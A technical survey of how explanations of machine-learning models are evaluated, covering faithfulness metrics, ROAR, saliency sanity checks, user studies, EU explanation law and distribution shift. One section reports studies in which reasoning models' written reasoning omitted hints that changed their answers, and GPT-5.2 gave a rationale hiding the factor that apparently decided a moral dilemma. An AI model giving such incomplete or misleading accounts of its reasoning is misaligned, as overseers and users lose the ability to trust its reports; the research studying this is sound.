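A different attribution does best on each test. Attribution A matches the single-feature drops exactly, but features 1 and 2 alone keep only 1 of the 20 points, because most of feature 1's contribution depends on features 3 and 4 being present. The top features of B keep 7 points by themselves. Removing the top features of C leaves only 1 point. Repeating the tests would not remove the disagreement, because it doesn't come from noise or calculation errors.

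### What a test has to specify

Shanklin and colleagues describe any test of this kind by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original (the comparisons), what counts as a favourable response from the model (the assessment), and how to combine the results into one number (the aggregation). For infidelity, the comparisons are the inputs x − I, the assessment is the squared error of the predicted drop, and the aggregation is an average. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, and a larger drop gives a better score.

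Eight published tests can be rewritten in this form, which makes some of their differences easier to see. For example, faithfulness correlation removes sets of features and correlates the resulting drops in score with the summed attributions of the removed features. Doubling every attribution would leave this correlation unchanged but could greatly worsen the infidelity. Which of the two tests to use depends on whether the user reads the attributions as predicted changes in score or only as relative sizes.

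All eight tests share the idea that an explanation should make a correct claim about the model's behaviour. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests differ mainly because the explanation doesn't specify what that claim is, rather than because researchers have rival ideas of faithfulness or imperfect measures of the same quantity. A list of important features might mean that the output depends on them, or that they are enough to produce it, and in the four-feature example these two readings have different best answers. On this view, no single metric is correct, and testers have to justify their choice by what people will use the explanation for.

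The argument is convincing for tests that check attributions or rationales by running a fixed model on altered inputs. But developers who may choose among legitimate tests could pick the one that makes their preferred method look best. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the three choices and the reasons for them, which would at least let others object.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The case study is US lending, where the law demands accurate explanations. A lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. According to the official interpretation of the federal rules, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender does not have to say how a factor counted against the applicant, and the rules do not prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons.

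In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method for choosing which factors a lender names in its notice to an applicant, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The method groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference in the log-odds of default among the factors, then selects those with the largest shares for the notice. Shanklin and colleagues show that this amounts to ranking possible notices by a version of faithfulness correlation, and they examine whether two of the choices in that test are justified in this setting.

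The first is the reference profile, which they argue should be close to the approval threshold because the notice should explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. One example in the official interpretation uses averages for applicants at or slightly above the passing score. A reference like this also shows applicants where they fell short. The bank's method allows such a profile, although the researchers' illustration used a more favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

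The Shapley method's treatment of joint effects is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

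Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. Suppose the penalty of 4 applies when either factor is bad, and both are. Correcting one then changes nothing, so the ranking would give neither factor any credit for a penalty they jointly caused. Shapley values give 2 to each factor in both cases, although correcting one removes the whole penalty in the first case and none of it in the second. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a rule that handles both cases, and the requirement that reasons be accurate does not provide one either. A lender using the Shapley method therefore still has to explain why shares of a joint effect should decide what an applicant is told.

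### When the test changes the data

Most of these tests remove features, which can produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data, such as a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out. This is a distribution shift caused by the test itself. If the model then fails, the tester cannot tell whether the missing pixels mattered or whether the model cannot handle such unusual images.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 76.68% of the images in the ImageNet collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and the original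 network had failed mainly because the altered images were unlike those it was trained on.

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester uses an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The better the ranking, the further accuracy should fall. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features.

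Gradients, integrated gradients and a related method called guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking on three collections of photographs, and usually did worse. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, did much better than random.

The retraining takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods, which required 540 altered datasets and five networks trained on each, or 2,700 training runs. Computation limits smaller comparisons too. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, and used small images because doing the same on ImageNet would have taken too much computation.

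ROAR also has a conceptual drawback, because it tests a different network from the one the explanation describes. Suppose a classifier diagnoses pneumonia from the opacity alone, with 80% accuracy, and an explanation correctly shows this. The tester removes the opacity from every image and retrains the classifier, which learns to use the marker instead and reaches 95% accuracy. Because accuracy has gone up, ROAR would rate a perfectly faithful explanation as worthless. Hooker and colleagues recommend first hiding any inputs that the original model is known to ignore, which would solve the problem here. For a large network, however, the tester often doesn't know which inputs those are.

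Duplicate cues cause a similar problem. In the hospital study by Zech and colleagues, many regions of an X-ray each revealed where it came from, so a retrained network could stay accurate without the metal token even if the original had relied on it. Hooker and colleagues test several levels of removal, so that accuracy drops once all the duplicate cues are gone.

In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found that the shape of the removed area can also affect the result. They blurred heatmaps before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another kind of smoothing improved it in 74. Blurring merges scattered pixels into patches, and removing a patch can remove a whole object. On photographs of birds, a retrained network was 71% accurate after a random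 half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% accurate after one random rectangle of the same area was removed.

This weakens the case for VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects, so some of their advantage may come from the shape of their heatmaps. ROAR fixes a flaw in simple deletion tests, but a good score is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the original model.

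### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

Randomisation checks do not require the tester to know the correct explanation. The tester erases what a model has learned and checks whether the explanation changes. If it stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the model learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested heatmap explanations in two ways. In one test, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

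Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of the network, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation failed because its heatmaps barely changed even when every layer was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without a trained model. These heatmaps could still look convincing because an object's outlines often seem relevant to identifying it.

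Integrated gradients gave mixed results. After randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmap, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had almost no correlation with the original. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, so the image remains visible in the heatmap regardless of what the network has learned. A person judging the heatmap by eye might not notice that the network had been randomised.

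Passing such a check does not prove that an explanation is right, since a method could respond to the parameters and still misrepresent them. A failure may not prove the explanation wrong either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images and the task. On tasks built from images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed.

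The same kind of check has since exposed a problem with how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and of versions of those models with random parameters. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had another language model describe them. They then gave that model passages with certain words highlighted, and it judged from the description whether the highlights matched where the feature was active. Accurate judgements are supposed to show that the feature has a clear meaning.

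In many settings the scores for random and trained models were similar, especially for the larger models. The accuracy with which the autoencoders rebuilt the activations didn't clearly distinguish them either. Only a control in which every word received fresh random numbers each time it appeared scored close to chance. The random and trained models' scores may be similar because text already has a sparse structure, since any given word is rare, and even a random network preserves some of that structure. A feature that responds only to one word is easy to describe but is little evidence of what the network has learned.

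Heap and colleagues also used a simple measure of how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, and this did differ between trained and random models. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features there represent broader ideas, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few words. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models, and they studied only one family of models and one collection of text. Earlier work on chess models and very small language models had found clear differences between trained and random versions. The result from Heap and colleagues is a reason to distrust a high average score when nobody has run the same procedure on a random network.

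### Reasons that language models give

A language model's account of its own reasons is harder to test because it contains no scores to compare with a measured drop. Two kinds of experiment suggest different answers about how far to trust these accounts.

In one test, researchers add a hint to a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one of the answers. In cases where the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. The comparison shows that the hint influenced these answers, so reasoning that leaves it out is incomplete.

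Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that newer models fall for planted cues less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. They propose measuring whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. The observer, another language model, sees a question and the first model's answer, and predicts its answer to a similar question. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The measure is

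gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For example, if the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10/30, or 33%, because it removes a third of the errors.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most came from real records, such as descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. Five other models acted as observers. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The average gain was highest for questions about diabetes, at 42.8%, and lowest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%.

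An explanation could help observers simply by containing sensible remarks about the case. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanation still helped more, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the model family, which they take as evidence that models have some privileged self-knowledge. The advantage was consistent but small, as the substitutes achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain. A model with access to only the question and the answer could therefore provide most of what helped the observers.

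Depending on the model, between about 6% and 15% of explanations misled all five observers into the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. The victims' sex seems to have decided both answers, but the explanation didn't mention it.

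The results of the two kinds of experiment can both be correct because they test different claims. Experiments with planted cues test whether an explanation leaves out a particular influence. The prediction test measures how much an explanation helps on average, over cases that differ in ordinary ways. A model could describe its usual criteria well enough to help with most patients and still never mention a cue that changes its answer for a few. The average gain is therefore relevant to someone who wants to know how a model weighs blood pressure against age, but much less reassuring to someone looking for a hidden influence, who needs to know about the exceptions. The models in the prediction test also had no obvious reason to conceal anything, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold for a model that did.

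## Whether explanations help people decide

A faithful explanation may not improve its reader's decisions. A radiologist might learn exactly how much weight the two-cue classifier gives to the hospital marker and still accept the classifier's diagnosis. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers have to choose a decision and score how well people make it with and without the explanation. Many studies instead measure something easier, such as whether people like the explanation.

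### The value of an explanation

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) use decision theory to define the value of an explanation. They first describe the decision by its possible actions, the possible states of the world, a utility that scores each combination of action and state, and a signal, which is the information the person has when deciding.

In their main example, a physician decides whether a patient should have a biopsy. The state is whether the patient has the disease. A biopsy has a utility of 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and not doing one has a utility of ε, a number between 0 and 1. The signal consists of the patient's data, a model's prediction and an explanation. If the probability of disease is p, a biopsy has an expected utility of p, so the physician should order one when p is greater than ε. Information is useful here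 only if it moves p from one side of ε to the other.

The framework compares people with an ideal reasoner, who knows the true probabilities linking signals to states and always takes the best action. With a signal V, this reasoner's expected utility is

R(V) = average over v of [ maximum over a of E(u(a, s) | v) ].

Nobody with the same signal can do better on average. R(∅) is the ideal reasoner's result when only the overall rate of the disease is known. Guo and colleagues use these benchmarks to define three values:

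- The theoretic value, R(X) − R(∅), is the most that anyone could gain from the features X of the individual case.
- The human-complementary value, R(X) − R(H), is the part of that gain that people's own decisions H, made without the explanation, do not already capture.
- The behavioural value is the average utility that people achieve with the explanation minus what they achieve without it.

The two-cue classifier at the new hospital shows how these values differ. A correct diagnosis scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so average utility equals accuracy. The classifier follows the marker, which is uninformative there, and contradicts the opacity in half of the cases. Suppose a doctor who sees both the X-ray and the diagnosis sides with the classifier in a random half of these disagreements, but in only a quarter of them when given an explanation that mentions the marker.

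| Decision-maker at the new hospital | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner who knows only that half of patients have pneumonia | 50% |
| Doctor without the explanation | 65% |
| Doctor with the explanation | 72.5% |
| Ideal reasoner who sees the X-ray | 80% |

The theoretic value is 30 percentage points, the human-complementary value is 15 and the behavioural value is 7.5. The explanation therefore gave this doctor half of the possible gain. A study that reported only the 7.5-point gain could not show whether the explanation was weak or the task left little to gain.

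### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. If z is the explanation, x the features and ŷ the prediction, then z is a fixed function of x and ŷ. Anyone who knows x and ŷ could work out z, so

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ).

The probabilities of the states and the best action stay the same. By the same argument, the prediction is redundant if the reasoner has every feature that the model used. The theoretic value therefore depends on the task, not the explanation method. Researchers can estimate it before they design an explanation, and choose another task if it is too low.

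People can still benefit from explanations because they do not use information perfectly. A doctor may miss a detail in an X-ray that a heatmap draws attention to. An explanation may also help someone judge whether the model is likely to be right. The doctor at the new hospital knows that a marker has no bearing on disease, so learning that the diagnosis depends on it is a reason to ignore the diagnosis. The ideal reasoner gains nothing from this only because the framework assumes that they already know how often the classifier is wrong at the new hospital, which a real doctor rarely knows. Given the proposition, designers need to say which human limitation an explanation is supposed to overcome.

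Guo and colleagues estimated the values for the biopsy example using two public collections of hospital records and chest X-rays, with ε set to 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the baseline utility. LIME, SHAP and two kinds of similar-case examples carried much less information by themselves, although the examples carried more than the LIME and SHAP scores. Most of the possible gain would have to come from helping physicians read the patient's data.

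These figures demonstrate the method but provide little evidence about real physicians. Guo and colleagues used blood tests for heart problems as a proxy for the disease and generated the "human" decisions by applying a rule to radiology reports. The human-complementary value was about 0.12, so the rule had captured very little of the available information. A radiologist might have captured far more. Guo and colleagues also had to group similar X-rays, because every image is unique and an ideal reasoner could otherwise appear perfect by memorising them.

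They then applied the framework to two earlier experiments with real participants. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They did poorly on their own, but heatmaps of important words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of the four kinds of explanation improved accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Those explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people already used in their unaided decisions, so researchers could have predicted the result from a pilot study without explanations.

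The framework also requires researchers to tell participants how their decisions will be scored. Hullman argues in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that the results of many user studies are very hard to interpret because the researchers don't do this. For example, a physician who considers a missed disease far worse than an unnecessary biopsy will order a biopsy when the probability of disease is 20%. If the researchers count an unnecessary biopsy as being as bad as a missed disease, they will mistake a difference in priorities for bad judgement.

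### Results from studies of decisions

The largest synthesis of experiments, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), gives little support to the idea that explanations generally help people decide. It combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Guo and colleagues describe it as a meta-analysis of 370 studies, but 370 is the number of effect sizes, and one experiment could contribute several.

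Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The effect was positive when people were better than the AI (0.46) and negative when the AI was better (−0.54). For example, one research team gave people the same kind of AI assistance on different tasks:

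| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns explanations, because the studies with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. The results also varied greatly, and there were too few studies to tell whether explanations help with some types of AI but not with others. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so few could have involved the fluent written explanations that language models now produce.

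Some later results resemble this average. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under successive conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with its predictions and a heatmap. Only the improvement from the predictions was statistically significant.

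Written reasoning helped more in a randomised experiment with 101 American radiologists. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked each radiologist to diagnose 20 published cases. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The advice was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. The list of five had no clear benefit.

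The 7.2-point advantage has an interval of 0.3 to 14.2, and it was not statistically significant in every analysis. Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also changed its answers, which were right in 80% of the cases, compared with 75% for the plain diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning, although this also removed cases where the advice could have made the most difference. The reasoning still came out ahead in a different analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

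Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice offer little support for this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the plain diagnosis 30.6% of the time and the step-by-step version 30.4%. With the list of five, they followed a wrong first suggestion 80.0% of the time. GPT-4 made only a handful of errors in each format, and not always on the same cases, so these percentages are imprecise. Still, they suggest that the reasoning may have improved accuracy in some way other than by helping radiologists detect errors.

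### When the model is biased

A harder test for explanations is whether they help people avoid being misled by a model that relies on a shortcut. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each participant diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the researchers deliberately used biased models. A random half of the participants also saw heatmaps as explanations.

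The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of these models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, so a clinician who understood them had good reason to reject the diagnosis.

| AI assistance | Change from the 73.0% accuracy without AI |
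|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 of the points lost to the biased models, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit therefore can't be ruled out, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave much of the loss in place. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The clinicians in this experiment had a warning comparable to the highlighted marker in the two-cue example, and mostly did not use it well enough to recover. A doctor who sees that marker highlighted may therefore not discount the diagnosis.

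### Five outcomes that studies confuse

Following wrong advice from a system is called over-reliance, and rejecting good advice is under-reliance. Studies often try to assess explanations without measuring either. They may report any of the following outcomes, and success on one does not guarantee success on another:

| Outcome | Typical measurement |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of how clear or pleasant the explanation is |
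| Trust | Ratings of confidence in the system, or willingness to use it |
| Prediction of the model | How often a person can forecast the model's output |
| Appropriate reliance | How often a person accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice |
| Decision quality | Accuracy or utility of the final decision |

Trust is the easiest measure to misread. Suppose a doctor always follows the two-cue classifier. An explanation that destroys this trust, so that the doctor goes back to judging by the opacity, raises accuracy at the new hospital from 50% to 80% but lowers it at the original hospital from 95% to 80%. More trust is good only where the system is accurate enough to justify it, so a rise in trust does not by itself show a benefit.

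People can also predict a model's output without knowing whether it is right. Someone who has learned that the classifier follows the marker can predict every diagnosis it makes, at either hospital, without knowing which ones are correct. In the prediction test by Mayne and colleagues, explanations from language models helped observers forecast the models' later answers, but this does not show that the explanations helped observers judge whether those answers were right.

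Appropriate reliance is closer to decision quality, but the two can also differ. A person may reject a wrong diagnosis and then choose another wrong one. Average accuracy can also hide a change in reliance. If an explanation makes people accept more advice, whether right or wrong, their average accuracy rises when most of the advice is right, but they also become more likely to accept the occasional wrong advice. This is why separate figures for right and wrong advice matter in studies like the radiology experiment.

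### Placebo explanations

Most experiments compare people who receive an explanation with people who receive none. This comparison can't show whether the content of the explanation caused any difference, because any added text might make people slow down, look again at the case or feel that the system is competent. To separate these effects, researchers can use a placebo explanation, which sounds like a reason but gives the reader no new information.

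Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested the effect of explanations using chess puzzles. After a wrong move in practice, participants saw the best move. One group saw only the move. A placebo group also read messages that told them nothing new, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third group also read useful explanations, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All participants then solved new puzzles without help and received a score based on speed and number of moves.

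| Explanation | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, the placebo group scored significantly higher than the group without explanations. A new explanation method with that result would have looked successful if the study had ended there. In the test, the group given useful explanations scored significantly higher than the placebo group, but its advantage over the group without explanations was not significant.

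Participants' opinions of the chess explanations did not show which ones had taught them something. Satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, and the useful explanations were not rated higher for explanatory power than the placebo. Shymanski and colleagues had expected placebos to be more satisfying than no explanation. They suggest that the messages may have annoyed people, since the rest of the screen blurred whenever one appeared. In a small earlier study of a nutrition app, Eiband and others found that placebo explanations did raise trust about as much as real ones. The chess results are tentative because only 70 of the 97 people who attempted the test puzzles remained after the researchers excluded incomplete, slow or error-filled attempts.

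The hotel-review experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed had a similar control, in which some participants saw heatmaps that highlighted random words. Their accuracy rose by 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for participants who saw the real heatmaps. The intervals overlap, so much of the apparent benefit may have had nothing to do with which words the model used. In the radiology experiment, the step-by-step reasoning was about three times as long as the plain diagnosis, so its benefit may also have had little to do with its content. But the list of five diagnoses was even longer and had no clear benefit, so length alone is unlikely to explain the result. A better control would have been a convincing reason of similar length that was unrelated to GPT-4's answer.

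### Faithful explanations and intelligible ones

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, argue that researchers have focused too much on faithfulness and too little on whether people can understand an explanation. Their example is detecting fake product reviews. A model may rely on statistical patterns in single words, but people look for personal detail, a coherent story and plausible emotion. An accurate list of the words that influenced the model would then be little help to a shopper.

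Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews and used the answers to instruct a language model to write explanations in similar terms. They then asked 166 people to rate these explanations and a display of highlighted words. People rated the written explanations higher for understandability, satisfaction, perceived trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. These ratings are impressions, and the study did not measure whether anyone became better at identifying fake reviews. The chess experiment shows how far impressions and performance can differ.

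The method could also mislead people. An explanation of the two-cue classifier that matched radiologists' expectations would mention the opacity but not the marker, so it could persuade them without showing that the classifier also relied on the marker, which they needed to know.

Whether an explanation must be faithful depends on what its recipient will use it for. The useful messages in the chess study came from the researchers and described chess, which is what a learner needs, rather than how the chess program had found its moves. Someone who wants to check a model for shortcuts needs a true account of the model, even if it takes effort to understand. Guo and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful explanation, and ask how much the explanation improves a specified decision. This resolves many of the disputes, but it is harder to apply when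 one explanation has several uses. The same text might help a patient understand a decision, a doctor make it and a lawyer challenge it.

### What "meaningful" requires in European law

European law gives some people a right to a meaningful explanation, mainly so that they can contest decisions. Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to certain fully automated decisions may demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because she failed an automated credit check.

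The court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every computational step is not enough, because the person could not use it to understand or challenge the decision. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the responsible authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

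According to the court, it may be enough to tell the person how much different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation and has the same weakness, since a true statement about one factor may leave out others that contributed to the result. The judgment sets a standard for what people must be able to learn but does not prescribe a method.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR provision, it includes decisions that are not fully automated. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment.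 An X-ray classifier would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device, a category outside Annex III, so a patient could not usually rely on Article 86.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to two new dates, the earlier being 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the same high-risk classification, so the right it grants may have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

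## How changed conditions break a model, and how the damage is measured

A doctor who learns that the two-cue classifier relies on the hospital marker still needs to know whether the marker carries the same information at the new hospital. That depends on which probabilities have changed between training and use. Some changes are easy to correct, but others make the model's rule wrong in a way that nobody can detect from new images, however many they collect.

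### Four kinds of shift

Let x be the input, such as an X-ray, and y the correct label, such as pneumonia. There are two ways to write their joint probability:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) × p(x) = p(x | y) × p(y).

Researchers classify a distribution shift by which of these parts changes and which stays the same.

- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, use photographs from wildlife cameras that differ in angle, lighting and background. The photographs look different at each site, but a given photograph shows the same species wherever it came from.
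- **Label shift:** p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. In the data that Zech and colleagues gathered, pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH. This would be a pure label shift if patients with the same diagnosis had similar images at both hospitals, but the metal tokens and other differences meant that they did not.
- **Concept shift:** p(y | x) changes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. In use, the classifier would see lesions before any doctor had marked them, so a lesion without ink would be more likely to be cancerous than one without ink in the training data.
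- **Subpopulation shift:** the data come from several groups g, so p(x, y) = Σ p(g) × p(x, y | g), and only the group shares p(g) change. For example, a set of satellite images covers regions such as Africa, Europe and the Americas. If a model is weak in one region, its average accuracy falls when more of the images come from there. Researchers often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the model does worst, because it does not depend on the shares.

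Real shifts often combine several of these.

### What happens to the X-ray classifier

At the new hospital, the marker agrees with the diagnosis in only half of the cases, so the classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 50%, while a rule based on opacity alone stays at 80%. The change in the marker affects both how common each kind of image is and what it implies about the patient:

| Opacity | Marker | Share of images in training | Share at the new hospital | With pneumonia in training | With pneumonia at the new hospital |
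|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 38.5% | 25% | 98.7% | 80% |
| absent | present | 11.5% | 25% | 82.6% | 20% |
| present | absent | 11.5% | 25% | 17.4% | 80% |
| absent | absent | 38.5% | 25% | 1.3% | 20% |

Suppose an engineer has unlabelled images from the new hospital and treats the problem as covariate shift. The standard correction weights each training image x by p(x at the new hospital)/p(x in training). Images on which the cues disagree get a weight of about 2.2, and the others get about 0.65. The four kinds of image then have the same proportions in the weighted training data as at the new hospital. But only 17.4% of the weighted images with an opacity and no marker show pneumonia, the same as before weighting, so the retrained classifier makes the same diagnoses. The engineer would also estimate from the weighted data that the classifier will be right 91% of the time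 at the new hospital, when the true figure is 50%.

A label shift would be much easier to correct, because the engineer would need only the new disease rate. If the marker still worked but only 10% of patients had pneumonia, the odds for every image would be one ninth as high. Subtracting ln 9 = 2.197 from every score would restore the best possible rule. The score for an image with a marker and no opacity would fall from +1.56 to −0.64, and the diagnosis would change to no pneumonia.

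### Why no method can promise success

Images from the new hospital show that something has changed, because the two cues now agree half of the time instead of 77%, but they don't show which cue has stopped working. A clinic could have the same mix of images as the new hospital, with 25% of each of the four kinds, if the marker still agreed with the diagnosis in 95% of cases but the scanner was so poor that opacity agreed in only 50%. Yet a patient whose image has an opacity and no marker would have an 80% chance of pneumonia at the new hospital and a 5% chance at the clinic. A method that sees only the labelled training data and the new images must give the same answer in both places, so it will be wrong in one of them.

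Shai Ben-David and colleagues expressed the same difficulty as a general bound in 2010. If S is the training distribution (the source), T is the new one (the target) and h is any rule from the class H that the developer considers, then

error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The first term on the right is the rule's ordinary test error. The second, ½ d(S, T), is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in H, between how often the two rules disagree on S and how often they disagree on T. Estimating it requires only unlabelled images. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single rule in H can achieve. It is small only if some rule works well on both, and measuring it requires correct labels from T.

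Suppose H contains only the marker rule and the opacity rule. They disagree on 23% of the training images and 50% of the new ones, so the second term is 27 percentage points. At the new hospital, the opacity rule has the lowest total error, 20% + 20%, so λ is 40%. The bound for the marker rule is then 5% + 27% + 40% = 72%, compared with its true error of 50%. At the clinic, λ is only 10%, so the bound is 42%. The terms the engineer can measure are the same in both places, so the bounds differ only because of λ.

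The bound is also a poor guide to choosing a rule. Its last two terms are the same for every rule in H, so it is lowest for the rule with the lowest training error, which here is the marker rule.

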